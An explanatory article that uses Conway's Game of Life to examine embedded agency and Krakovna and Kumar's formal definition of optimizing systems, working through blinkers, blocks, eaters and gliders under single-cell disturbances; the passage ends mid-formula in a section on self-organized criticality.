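# Optimizers, agents and boundaries in Conway's Game of Life

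## The Game of Life and the problem of agents inside their world

Conway's Game of Life, usually called Life, is a cellular automaton that the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised around 1970. A cellular automaton is a mathematical model in which a grid of simple cells change in step according to the states of their neighbours. In Life, the grid is infinite, each square cell is either live or dead, and one fixed rule updates them all. A person chooses which cells start out live, and the rule determines everything after that. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced Life to the readers of *Scientific American*, and it has had a devoted following ever since.

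Some researchers use Life to study what an agent is when it is made of the same stuff as the world around it. Any creature or machine in Life would be an arrangement of live and dead cells, subject to the same rule as the cells next to it. This raises the questions of where such a thing ends and its surroundings begin, and what would count as its doing something rather than something merely happening there.

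### The rule

Every cell has eight neighbours, four that share a side with it and four that share a corner. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live; with fewer or more, it dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours and otherwise stays dead. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) formally defines the game by its grid, two cell states, neighbourhood and local rule.

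Conway tried many rules before settling on this one. According to Gardner, he wanted a rule under which there was no simple proof that any starting pattern would grow forever, but some patterns appeared to. He also wanted some simple patterns to change for a long time before they vanished, stopped changing or entered a repeating cycle.

The blinker, three live cells in a row, is small enough to run by hand. The table gives the number of live neighbours for each cell on and around it, with the live cells in bold.

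| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row of the blinker | 1 | **1** | **2** | **1** | 1 |
| Row below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The centre cell has two live neighbours and stays alive. The two end cells have one each and die. Among the dead cells, only the ones directly above and below the centre have exactly three live neighbours, so those two come alive and the blinker is now vertical. In the second generation, the same counts apply with the table rotated a quarter turn, so the centre stays alive, the top and bottom cells die, and the cells to the left and right of the centre come alive, restoring the original row.

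All of this depends on the update being simultaneous. If a player removed the two end cells before looking for births, a single live cell would remain, no births would occur, and the board would be empty one step later. Gardner passed on Conway's precaution for players using counters and a checkerboard, which was to put a second black counter on every cell about to die and a white one on every cell about to be born, check the board, and only then clear the dead cells.

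The rule is deterministic, so each board has exactly one successor, but a board can have several predecessors. For example, a board with one live cell and a board with none both lead to an empty board, so the result doesn't show which came before.

### The common patterns

A block is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each touches the other three and survives, while no dead cell touches more than two of them, so nothing is born. Conway called such unchanging patterns still lifes. The blinker, which repeats in place, is an oscillator.

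The glider has five live cells. In each generation two of them die and two dead cells come alive, and after four generations the original shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. Patterns that repeat while moving are called spaceships, but unlike a billiard ball, a glider does not keep the same parts as it moves. Only one of the five positions live at the start is live in the fourth generation, and by then it forms a different part of the shape. Conway's group found the glider rather than designing it. Wolfram recounts in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* that it appeared 69 generations into the history of the R-pentomino, another five-cell pattern, whose fate the group was trying to follow.

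An eater is a still life that destroys certain incoming gliders and then returns to its original form. The usual one has seven live cells. According to *Eater 1*, an entry in the enthusiasts' encyclopedia LifeWiki, it recovers from a glider in four generations, and Bill Gosper, then at MIT, discovered late in 1971 that it could act as an eater. It can also consume blinkers and some larger spaceships.

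Gosper had already found the glider gun, an oscillator that emits a new glider every 30 generations. Each glider adds five live cells to the board, so the population grows without limit. This disproved Conway's conjecture that no finite pattern could do so, and in November 1970 it won Gosper's group at MIT the $50 Conway had offered for a proof or disproof before the end of that year. Wolfram describes the discovery as half search and half construction. People watching the R-pentomino had noticed a piece of debris, the "queen bee", that behaved in an orderly way for a while and then fell apart. Two suitably placed blocks kept it shuttling back and forth, and a collision between two queen bees produced a glider.

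Most boards are less orderly. A soup is a region of randomly set cells, and the typical soup changes for a long time before settling into ash, a scatter of still lifes and oscillators. In one of the earliest experiments of this kind, which Gardner reports, Robert Wainwright placed 4,800 live cells at random on a 120-by-120 field and followed them for 450 generations. The field thinned steadily, and 42 short-lived gliders formed along the way. For random starts with between a quarter and a half of the cells live, LifeWiki's *Soup* gives a final density of about 0.0287, or fewer than three live cells in a hundred. The R-pentomino behaves like a small soup. It takes 1,103 generations to settle, emits six gliders, and leaves eight blocks, four beehives (a six-cell still life), four blinkers and three other small still lifes.

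### How fast influence can travel

Since a cell responds only to its eight neighbours, no change can spread faster than one cell per generation, counting a diagonal step as one cell. Conway called this limit the speed of light, and Life enthusiasts write it c. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in terms of the information needed to predict a cell's state. Predicting one generation ahead requires the three-by-three square centred on the cell, two generations requires the five-by-five square, and k generations requires a square 2k + 1 cells on a side. A forecast of one cell a hundred generations ahead may therefore depend on 40,401 cells, and a pattern a thousand cells away cannot affect a cell for a thousand generations.

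Movement into empty space is slower still. Conway proved in 1970 that no spaceship can travel faster than c/4 diagonally or c/2 along a row or column. *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) sets out the proof, which uses only simple arithmetic on the sum of each cell's x and y coordinates.

Suppose that no live cell starts with a sum above 0. A cell with sum 1 has exactly three neighbours with sums of 0 or less, so it can come alive in the first generation only if all three are live. A cell with sum 2 has only one such neighbour, so it cannot come alive in the first generation. To come alive in the second, it would need three live neighbours in generation one, and only three could be live: its two neighbours with sum 1 and its diagonal neighbour with sum 0. But for both sum-1 cells to have been born, the sum-0 cell must have started with four live neighbours,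 in which case it dies in generation one. The cell with sum 2 therefore cannot come alive in the second generation either.

So the sum at the front of a pattern can rise by at most 1 every two generations. A diagonal step raises the sum by 2, so it takes at least four generations. A step along a row or column raises it by 1, so it takes at least two. The glider moves at exactly the diagonal limit.

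These lower limits apply only to finite patterns moving into empty space. A disturbance can travel through a pattern already on the board at the full speed c. Gardner describes an infinite regular grid of blocks in which a single extra live cell can disappear within two generations and leave the grid intact, or start a collapse that spreads outward at c, depending on where the cell is placed.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

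Most theories of rational choice begin with an agent separate from its environment, with fixed channels that carry observations in and actions out. When this separation is assumed in advance, it is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show how this boundary simplifies the agent's problem. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no controller. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot carry a complete model of it, and whatever happens to the world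 can happen to her.

The purest Alexei in the literature is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ so that shorter ones count more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its run. No computer can carry out this calculation, though AIXI's environments are all computable. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of different, more powerful stuff than its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. No pattern in Life has that protection. People have built working computers out of Life cells, but a stray glider that hits one may change what it computes or wreck it.

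Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an embedded agent: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of its surroundings. Any finite pattern on an infinite board automatically has every mark except the third, so it is embedded but not necessarily an agent. Somebody would have to build a pattern that can reason about itself and improve itself, and a block or a glider can do neither.

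Lewandowski and colleagues show that channels can, in a limited sense, be recovered from the inside. For any finite set of cells, the set and the ring of cells around it together determine the set's state one generation later, so the ring works as an input. They prove that if a pattern's internal state takes its input from exactly such a ring, the pattern relates to the rest of the board just as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent relates to an environment it sees only in part. They offer Life as proof that worlds of this kind exist, and do not propose to program an agent in it. The result leaves the choice of cells open, because every finite region has a ring. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer the region around a glider to one that holds half the glider and some empty space, and the glider will soon leave either region.

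### Why Life

Part of the Game of Life's appeal is that its physics is not in dispute. The rules fit in two sentences, there is no noise or hidden variable, and the same starting board always produces the same history. The rules refer only to cells, so anyone who wants to talk about agents, bodies or actions has to say which arrangements of cells they mean. They can then test a definition that sounds sensible in prose on a block, a glider or an eater, and can find out within minutes if it gives an absurd answer.

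There are plenty of patterns to test, because enthusiasts have spent more than half a century cataloguing them, lately through automated searches over trillions of starting boards. Wolfram treats the catalogue as a record of engineering. He cautions that people mostly looked for things they already wanted, such as guns and reflectors, so the collection is a poor sample of what Life does when left alone. By his classification, Life is also just one of many automata with similarly complex behaviour. He adds that although Life's rules are known, many questions about what a pattern will do can only be answered by running it.

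Three groups use the Game of Life. Researchers in agent foundations, the study of what agency and optimization are, test definitions on Life patterns. One is Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that moves from many starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances. Artificial-life researchers ask which features of organisms, such as self-maintenance, can appear in such a simple world. Some go further; *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026), for example, treats cellular automata as an example of "livingness" in their own right, parallel to biology. Philosophers, most notably Daniel Dennett, have used Life to argue about free will by asking whether anything in a fully determined world could properly be said to avoid or to choose.

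### What would it have done elsewhere?

People often describe agents by what they would do in other circumstances. For example, a thermostat would have switched the heating on if the room had been colder. But in a deterministic world, the room could not have been colder, given how the world began.

An agent's reasoning can break down when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the standard formula for what would follow, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), gives 0/0. An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing. It then takes the five, which makes the proven statement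 true, because a conditional with a false first half is always true. Löb's theorem implies that an agent of a certain simple design will find this proof if it searches long enough, and so will always take the five.

A researcher looking at Life from outside has an easier time, but still has to specify what a counterfactual question means. For example, we might ask whether a glider crossing an empty board would have survived if an eater had stood in its path. The rule and the starting board fix a single history, which contains no eater, so the researcher has to construct a second board from the first. This requires deciding whether "the glider" means only its five live cells or also the dead cells around them, which matter just as much to what happens next. The researcher also has to choose which of the glider's four phases to place on the new board, and which cell states to use where the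 glider and its new surroundings overlap. Different choices produce different boards, and the glider dies on some of them and flies past the eater on others. Until someone fixes a procedure for making these choices, the question of what a pattern would do elsewhere has no answer in Life, and any definition of a goal or of resistance to disturbance that relies on it is incomplete.

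## The eater: defining optimization by robustness

In 2021 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar formalized the definition of an optimizing system that Flint had given in prose a year earlier, so that anyone could apply it to a block, a glider or an eater. To do this, they proposed a fixed procedure for placing a Life pattern in new surroundings. By their definition the eater is an optimizing system and the block and glider are not, but this result depends on a measure of size that they left open.

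### Flint's definition

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from anywhere in a large set of states, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, the target set. It must also keep doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it is released, even if it is pushed while it rolls. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in.

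His first worked example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It repeatedly adjusts a guess x in the direction that lowers the function (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2). If each step is 0.1 times the slope, a guess of 1 moves to 1.4, then to 1.4224, then to 1.4092, approaching 1.4142. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.2 halfway through, the program still reaches the answer, only later. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after that kind of interference.

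Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, which is too broad. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. A guess of 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. With steps of this size, a guess of 3 jumps to −5.4, then to about 53, and never comes back. These exceptions don't invalidate the definition, but they do mean that each basin has to be worked out case by case. The eater's basin also turned out to differ from its first description.

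Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by its results: an outcome that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would have been unlikely to come about by itself. Flint looks at whether a system gets back on course, and he does not assume that it contains an agent. He compares optimizing systems in three respects:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
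- **Duality** is how cleanly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. A robot carrying a vase divides easily. A tree grows towards its full size, and sprouts again if someone cuts it at the trunk, but no part of it stands to the rest as the robot stands to the vase.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. A few altered bits in the robot's memory can send the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will generally make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley.

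Making a system more robust in one way can make it less robust in another. Suppose a robot must move the ball to the bottom of the valley. It can lift the ball over a barrier that gravity alone could not get it past. But the robot can also break, and one flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top.

### Putting a pattern on a board

Krakovna and Kumar represent an agent and its environment by the same kind of object. A pattern p is a function that gives every cell (i, j) of the infinite grid the value true, for live, or false, for dead. The agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells. The environment, which they call the context c, is also a pattern. A third pattern, the mask m, marks the cells where the agent goes. They call the operation that combines the three instantiation:

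c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

Where the agent and the context overlap, the agent's cells replace the context's. By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one of them. A block's mask is a four-by-four square, with the block in the middle and a ring of twelve dead cells around it.

This gives a definite meaning to questions about what a glider would have done if an eater had been in its path. The glider brings its surrounding dead cells with it, and whoever asks the question sets the glider's phase and position when writing down p. Krakovna and Kumar expect the same approach to work in other deterministic worlds that evolve in discrete steps, provided two states can be combined into a third.

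### Robustness as a formal property

The rule turns any starting board into an endless sequence of boards, which Krakovna and Kumar call a computation. A property P is a set of boards. A computation achieves P if it reaches a board in P, and it fixes P if every board from some generation onwards is in P. A blinker, for example, achieves the property "a horizontal blinker here" but doesn't fix it, because the blinker is horizontal only every other generation.

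The difference disappears for stable properties, which a board never loses once it has them. Any property can be made stable by adding every later board that its members lead to, though this may enlarge the target considerably. For example, stabilizing "a glider exactly here and nothing else" requires adding the glider's infinitely many later positions along the diagonal.

A pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, the board c(p) goes on to achieve P. Here P is Flint's target set, and the variety in C replaces his perturbations. The basin of attraction is the largest such C. Since each context is tested separately, this is the set of all contexts c for which c(p) goes on to achieve P.

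Flint pictured someone intervening from outside while the system was running. Krakovna and Kumar put all the variation at the start, because many disturbances can come from inside the world. A glider that will hit the pattern after k generations is already on the starting board, so C can include it. They acknowledge that one could also study interventions from outside. These would cover more disturbances, since they can change any cell at any time, while a context can cause only changes that follow from the rule.

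The formal version also avoids an objection to Flint's wording. One critic argued that "despite perturbations" is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, the system will reach the target by the definition of a basin, and if it pushes the system outside, the definition doesn't guarantee that it will. This is right about a single push, but someone who knocks a ball uphill every second can keep it in a valley forever without letting it reach the bottom. In the formal version, a gun firing at a pattern is part of the context, and the resulting board either achieves P or does not.

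### What the eater achieves

Let p be an eater, and let P contain a single board, which has only the eater on it. Krakovna and Kumar compare this to the ball in the valley, because many different starting boards end in the same state. They originally claimed that the eater was robust for P in any context containing only spaceships travelling towards it. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, replied that the spaceships have to be gliders coming along a particular diagonal, and perhaps in a particular phase. Krakovna and Kumar corrected the example.

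Altair was right about the diagonal. *eater2 (2)*, an entry in the Life Lexicon (a dictionary of Life terms), describes a larger eater that can consume a glider in a position that would destroy the ordinary one. His worry about phase is unfounded, at least for gliders that start some distance away. A glider passes through all four phases as it approaches, and the eater does not change until the glider reaches it, so the starting phase affects only the time of arrival.

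Altair also corrected the definition of the basin. Krakovna and Kumar had identified it with the set of approaching spaceships, but many patterns die out on their own. A single live cell far from the eater dies in one generation and leaves only the eater on the board, so that context also belongs in the basin.

The choice of P matters just as much. Suppose P contains only the board with an eater and nothing else, and a glider passes the eater at a safe distance and flies off. The eater is unharmed, but the context fails because the glider never disappears from the board. If P instead contained every board with an intact eater in the right place, the same context would pass, and so would one with a block a hundred cells away. An eater does well whether the target requires clearing the board or only surviving, but its basin is different for each.

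Krakovna and Kumar also reverse the definition by holding C fixed and looking for the smallest property that p achieves in every context in C, which they call the minimal property. They relate it to a behavioural objective, a goal that a system appears to have, given what it does in a range of situations. Suppose C has just one context, containing a glider that the eater will consume. If we measure a property by the number of boards in it, a minimal property has one board, which can be any board from that history, including one where the glider is still approaching. If we add the empty context, in which the eater never changes, the eater alone is the only board that the two histories share, so it becomes the only minimal property and the eater's apparent goal is no longer ambiguous.

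According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1/Snippet*, the ordinary eater is the smallest pattern that can eat a glider and is the thirteenth most common still life. This fits Flint's view that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them.

### Why the block fails

Krakovna and Kumar compare the block to a bottle cap, which stays in place but does little else and can be dislodged by a small disturbance. One extra live cell is enough to disrupt the block if it is level with the top row, with one empty column between it and the block. In the diagram, O is a live cell and a dot is a dead one.

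```
Generation 0     Generation 1     Generation 2

 . . . . .        . . . . .        . . O . .
 . O O . O        . O O O .        . O . O .
 . O O . .        . O O O .        . O . O .
 . . . . .        . . . . .        . . O . .
```

The block's cells survive as usual, while the extra cell has no live neighbours and dies. But until it dies, it is a neighbour of the two cells in the empty column that are level with the block. These cells also touch both cells on the block's right-hand side, so each has three live neighbours and comes alive. The block becomes a rectangle three cells wide and two high.

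In the rectangle, the four corner cells have three live neighbours each and survive. The two middle cells have five each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle column have three live neighbours each and come alive. The result is a beehive, in which every live cell has exactly two live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three. The beehive therefore never changes, and the block does not return.

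The extra cell lies just outside the block's mask, so it counts as a context. If P is the board with the block alone, the block is not robust for P within any set that includes this context. If the cell had been one column further away, it would have died without causing any births, and the context would have passed the test.

Life enthusiasts often describe this kind of fragility in terms of changes to the pattern itself. For instance, a block regrows any single deleted cell but may not survive a live cell placed right beside it. The default mask rules out both changes at the start because it covers every live cell of the agent and every cell touching one, so the block always starts complete, with a clear margin. Under these definitions, the context can remove or add a cell only later, if something in it reaches the block and has exactly that effect. Such a context may not exist for a given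 change.

A different mask would allow these changes. If it covered only the live cells, the context could put live cells right next to the block. If it left out one corner of the block, the context would determine whether that corner was live, and a dead corner would be a deletion. The same pattern with the same target therefore has a different basin for each mask, so any claim about a pattern's robustness should include the mask as well as P and C.

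### The missing measure of size

The calculation shows that the block fails in one context, but the eater also fails in many contexts, such as when a glider arrives on the wrong diagonal. The block was also the first known eater, because it can consume the beehives that a queen bee leaves behind without being damaged. So both patterns are robust for themselves in some contexts and not in others. To call only the eater an optimizing system, we need to be able to say that its basin is larger.

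Krakovna and Kumar treat robustness as a matter of degree, so a pattern looks more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller. They considered several ways to measure size but did not settle on one. They suggest that the size of a property could be the number of boards that have it, the average number of live cells on those boards, the average area those cells occupy, or the property's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

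Counting contexts doesn't distinguish the eater from the block, because both have infinite basins. A lone cell could die in infinitely many places without affecting either pattern. If every context has finitely many live cells, the two basins are also the same size, because all finite patterns can be put in a single numbered list. Using complexity to measure the size of a property has a different problem. The set of all possible boards has a very short description, so it would count as one of the smallest targets, even though every pattern achieves it immediately in every context. Another option is to measure how likely a pattern is to reach P in a randomly chosen context, but the result would depend on how the contexts were chosen.

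The same difficulty led Krakovna and Kumar to withdraw one of their examples. They had listed the empty board as an optimizing system because if one or two live cells are added, they die and leave the board empty again. They then realized that this would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. Any such pattern has endless empty space around it, and one or two live cells placed far enough away will die there too. They revised their account on the grounds that a definition that everything satisfies is not very interesting.

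One reader thought the result should have been accepted. Suppose two planets are about to collide twenty light-years from Earth. Nothing people on Earth do can prevent the collision, so the planets form an optimizing system, though an uninteresting one, which we can study separately from Earth. Likewise, a lone cell in Life can die before a distant eater could affect it, so we can treat the two as independent. This view is consistent and may help us separate the different processes on a board. But it still attributes to a block robustness that comes from the empty space around it.

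Flint's critics had found a general form of the problem. Adding a thousand variables that reset to zero at every step lets any system reach the same target from vastly more starting states. The system then appears to be a much stronger optimizer, although nothing of interest has changed. In physics one might object that the extra variables are an artificial description. In Life the cells are all there is, so that dispute doesn't arise, but empty cells behave in nearly the same way as the added variables, since a lone live cell among them dies in one generation.

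### Bottle caps and attractors

Daniel Filan proposed the bottle cap as a counterexample to earlier definitions of optimization. A cap keeps water in a bottle, a tiny fraction of the places the water could be, yet nobody would call the cap an optimizer. Flint replies that the target set is no smaller than the basin, since both consist of the states with the water inside. If someone moves a molecule out of the bottle, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

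A critic of Flint's answer imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Given enough time, all the water in the room will end up in the bottle. This is an optimizing system if the basin includes every position in the room, but not if it includes only positions inside the bottle, even though the bottle behaves the same way in both cases. Krakovna and Kumar define the basin as the largest set of contexts that works. People can therefore no longer change whether a system counts as optimizing by choosing a smaller basin, though they can still choose the target.

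The block does better than a bottle cap on Flint's test, since a block that loses a cell recovers it. The comparison between a glider and a satellite is also looser than it looks. A collision may destroy a glider or redirect it, and the glider does not tend to return to its old path. However, no debris spreading through empty space can overtake a glider, because the glider moves at the diagonal speed limit. Let P be the set of boards with a glider beyond some distant line, and let C include boards with any finite mess that starts well behind the glider. The glider is robust for P within C, and C is enormous. Similarly, a satellite does not return to its orbit after a nudge, but a satellite in low orbit will lose height through drag and fall to Earth despite small nudges, so it is an optimizing system if the target is wreckage on the ground.

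Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, discusses several of these cases in *Defining optimization* and concludes that there is still no accepted formal definition of optimization. For any system, someone can declare that whatever happened was the target. Dovetail does not regard this trick as a serious threat, but thinks a good definition should make clear what is wrong with it. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the trick amounts to choosing a C with only one context, and it stops working once C contains contexts that lead to different outcomes.

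Simple attractors are a harder case for the definition. A metal bar with one hot end settles to an even temperature from almost any starting distribution, and a large planet gathers up smaller ones nearby. Flint accepts that the planets qualify as optimizers and that his definition does not yet capture agency. Dovetail likewise counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. One of Flint's critics argued that learning sets agents apart. An agent can steer toward an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas an eater's shape fixes its response to a glider in advance. Krakovna and Kumar describe something closer to an agent, a hypothetical "mobile eater" that travels the board looking for patterns to consume. It would have a larger basin than the ordinary eater.

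Dovetail also raises the practical problem that a formal definition may settle what counts as an optimizing system without giving anyone a way to check. Running a board can confirm that it achieves P if it does so soon enough, but a million generations without success don't rule out success later. If C is infinite, nobody can run every case.

### Changing the target

Krakovna and Kumar define retargetability in terms of robustness. Let G be a set of properties that serve as possible goals. A pattern p is retargetable for G if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each goal in G, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. A pattern is more retargetable when the goals are more numerous or more interesting, when C is larger, and when the changes are smaller. They connect this to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of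 intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

One of their examples is a glider gun. They divide the board into four quadrants, and each goal is for the gun's gliders to travel into a particular quadrant. Rotating the gun changes which goal it achieves. For C they use still lifes that stay clear of the gun and its line of fire in all four rotations. The rotation is a small change only if we measure it by complexity, because "rotate it a quarter turn clockwise" is a short instruction, but carrying it out alters a large part of the gun.

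Their other example is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape of symbols, built out of Life cells. Each goal corresponds to an input, so placing a different input on the tape changes the goal without changing the machinery. Krakovna and Kumar call this a small change by every measure they considered (complexity, area, and number of cells altered). That is true of short inputs, but a random input of a million symbols takes up a lot of tape and has no short description, so retargeting the machine requires a much larger change for some goals than for others.

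They therefore suggested that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change to the tape gives the machine a new goal, a stray glider that hits the tape in the right way may make the same change, and the machine will no longer achieve its original goal.

The definitions allow a pattern to be both, however. A designer changes the tape directly, under the mask, before the first generation, while a context can alter only the cells outside the mask and affects the tape only if something from those cells reaches it. A designer could therefore give new goals to a machine with a well-protected tape, and the machine could still be robust in a wide range of contexts. The protection would be hard to build, because an ordinary eater stops gliders only on particular paths. Larger eaters can cover several neighbouring paths, but a shield would have to deal with every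 path that leads to the tape, and with other kinds of debris.

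## The block: what one changed cell does

Krakovna and Kumar's default mask keeps a pattern whole when it goes onto the board, so their definitions do not cover direct damage to the pattern. The smallest such damage is a toggle, which switches one cell from live to dead, or from dead to live, and then lets the rule run on. A block is small enough that we can work out the result of every toggle by hand.

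### Repair, destruction and conversion

Suppose we delete one of the block's four cells. The other three touch each other, so each has two live neighbours and survives. The empty position touches all three, so a cell comes alive there. No other dead cell touches more than two live cells, so the block is back after one generation.

A live cell added against one side does far more harm. Here it sits at the right-hand end of the top row.

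```
Gen. 0    Gen. 1    Gen. 2    Gen. 3    Gen. 4

. . .     . O .     . O .     . O .     . . .
O O O     O . O     O . O     . O .     . . .
O O .     O . O     . . .     . . .     . . .
```

The two block cells next to the addition now have four live neighbours each, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one above the middle of the row and one below the added cell. In the next generation the two bottom cells die because each has only one live neighbour, leaving three cells in an upside-down V. The ends of the V then die while a cell comes alive between them. This leaves a pair, which dies in the next generation because each cell has only one live neighbour.

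If the added cell touches only a corner of the block, the result is a boat, a still life with five cells.

```
Gen. 0    Gen. 1

O O .     O O .
O O .     O . O
. . O     . O .
```

When a live cell is added diagonally next to a corner of the block, the block cell at that corner has four live neighbours and dies. The added cell has one and dies too. The two empty cells that touch both of them have three live neighbours each and come alive, and the pattern doesn't change after that.

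The three outcomes are repair, destruction and conversion. A repair leaves no trace of the damage on the board, but after a conversion, the direction in which the boat points shows which corner the extra cell touched. Conversion to a boat counts as failure if the target is "a block here", but not if the target is "some still life here".

Cells that don't touch the block can also matter if they share a dead neighbour with it. The table covers the six-by-six square centred on the block. All the positions in a row of the table are equivalent by symmetry.

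| Toggled cell | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | Block returns after one generation |
| Touching a side | 8 | Empty board after four generations |
| Touching only a corner | 4 | Boat after one generation |
| One-cell gap, level with the block | 8 | Beehive after two generations |
| One-cell gap, one step past the end of a side | 8 | Empty board after five generations |
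| One-cell gap, straight out from a corner | 4 | Added cell dies, block unchanged |

In the fifth row, the added cell dies but first causes a birth next to the block's side, which recreates the destructive case above. Of the 36 toggles, 16 destroy the block, 12 convert it and 8 leave it as it was. Beyond the square, an added cell shares no dead neighbour with the block, so it dies without affecting it.

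### Why larger patterns break

A live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, so it dies if it has two and loses one, or has three and gains one. Every live cell in a still life therefore has at least one neighbour whose toggling would kill it in the next generation. A pattern that recovers from every toggle would have to regrow any cells it lost.

A block recovers when any one of its cells is deleted, because each cell has three live neighbours, exactly the number that brings a dead cell to life. In the ordinary eater, only two of the seven cells have three live neighbours. The other five have two, so if one of them is deleted, it does not return in the next generation. Deleting the cell in the top left corner destroys the eater in six generations.

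```
Intact     Gen. 0     Gen. 1     Gen. 2     Gen. 3     Gen. 4     Gen. 5

O O . .    . O . .    . O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
O . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O O .    . O O .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    . . O .    . . O .    . O O .    . . . .    . . . O    . . . .
. . O O    . . O O    . . O O    . . O O    . O O O    . . O .    . . O O
. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . O .    . . . .
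```

The same eater recovers from a well-aimed glider in four generations. It is robust to a specific kind of collision that people found by searching, and this robustness has little to do with how much of the pattern changes.

Larger machines have more parts that can fail, and a fault in one part usually spreads to others. Many use gliders as signals, which must arrive on the right path at the right moment. If a toggle delays or diverts a glider, it may hit another glider that it should have missed. The *Life Lexicon* lists 71 essentially different collisions between two gliders, 28 of which leave nothing behind. Most of the others leave debris or a new moving or growing object. The messiest produces eight blinkers, four blocks, two other still lifes and four new gliders, and any of these gliders may hit something else.

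Designers can protect a machine against some of this. Eater 2, the larger eater that can take a glider where the ordinary one would be destroyed, works on four different paths. The 7×9 eater can eat gliders from two directions, according to the *Life Lexicon*. A highway robber removes a glider from one path without disturbing those on neighbouring paths. A row of robbers, each placed slightly behind and to one side of the last, can cover a band of adjacent paths. The row is at best a partial wall, because a glider can still get in from another direction or before a robber has reset, and other spaceships may damage the wall.

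Speed gives the fastest spaceships a simpler protection from behind. Like the glider, a ship moving at c/2 along a row or column is already at the speed limit for empty space, so debris that starts well behind it never catches up. A ship that leaves debris in its wake may lose this protection, because disturbances can travel faster through live cells. The *Life Lexicon* gives 2c/3 as the speed at which one kind of blinker trail burns away, fast enough to gain on any spaceship laying it. A ship can still be wrecked by a toggle right beside it or an obstacle ahead.

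In 2021 the Life enthusiast Oscar Cunningham described it as an open question whether any pattern recovers from every single-cell toggle. The empty board does so trivially, so the question is about patterns with live cells. A still life has few toggles to test because, as with the block, only its own cells and dead cells within two steps of them can matter. An oscillator needs the same test in each of its phases. The hard part is finding a candidate, since there are infinitely many patterns and a failed search through small ones doesn't rule out a large one.

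### Disturbing a settled board

Physicists have also studied whole boards, asking how long a disturbance lasts and how far it spreads when one cell is toggled after a soup has settled into ash. In a sandpile, adding a single grain may do nothing or start an avalanche of almost any size. The pile reaches this state by itself, because slopes that are too steep collapse and those that are too shallow build up, a process physicists call self-organized criticality. Its usual sign is a power law, in which the frequency of avalanches of duration t falls as t^−b for some fixed b. No duration is typical, and very long avalanches are rare but not negligible.

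Bak, Chen and Creutz (1989), in *Self-organized criticality in the 'Game of Life'*, claimed that Life does the same. This mattered to physicists because a sandpile conserves sand as it topples, apart from what falls off the edge, while Life conserves nothing. If Life was critical, conservation could not be the explanation for criticality. Two years later, Bennett and Bourzutschky argued that the apparent criticality came from boards that were too small. On a small board, even the longest avalanches end early, and a power law can fit the rest quite well.

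In a later paper, *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality*, Creutz reported 25,000 avalanches on a 512-by-512 board and 6,000 on a 1,024-by-1,024 board, all started by adding gliders. He saw "a hint of a power law" that fell off at long durations, which he thought might be due to the size of the boards. He called Life's criticality controversial.

Blok and Bergersen (1997), in *Effect of boundary conditions on scaling in the "game of Life"*, looked at the falling-off directly. They let random boards settle, then flipped 10,000 cells one at a time, waiting after each flip until the board was stable or repeating again. They flipped only live cells and their immediate neighbours, because most other flips create a lone cell that dies at once. The share of disturbances lasting at least t generations closely fitted the formula

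C(t) = t^(1−b) × e^(−t/T)

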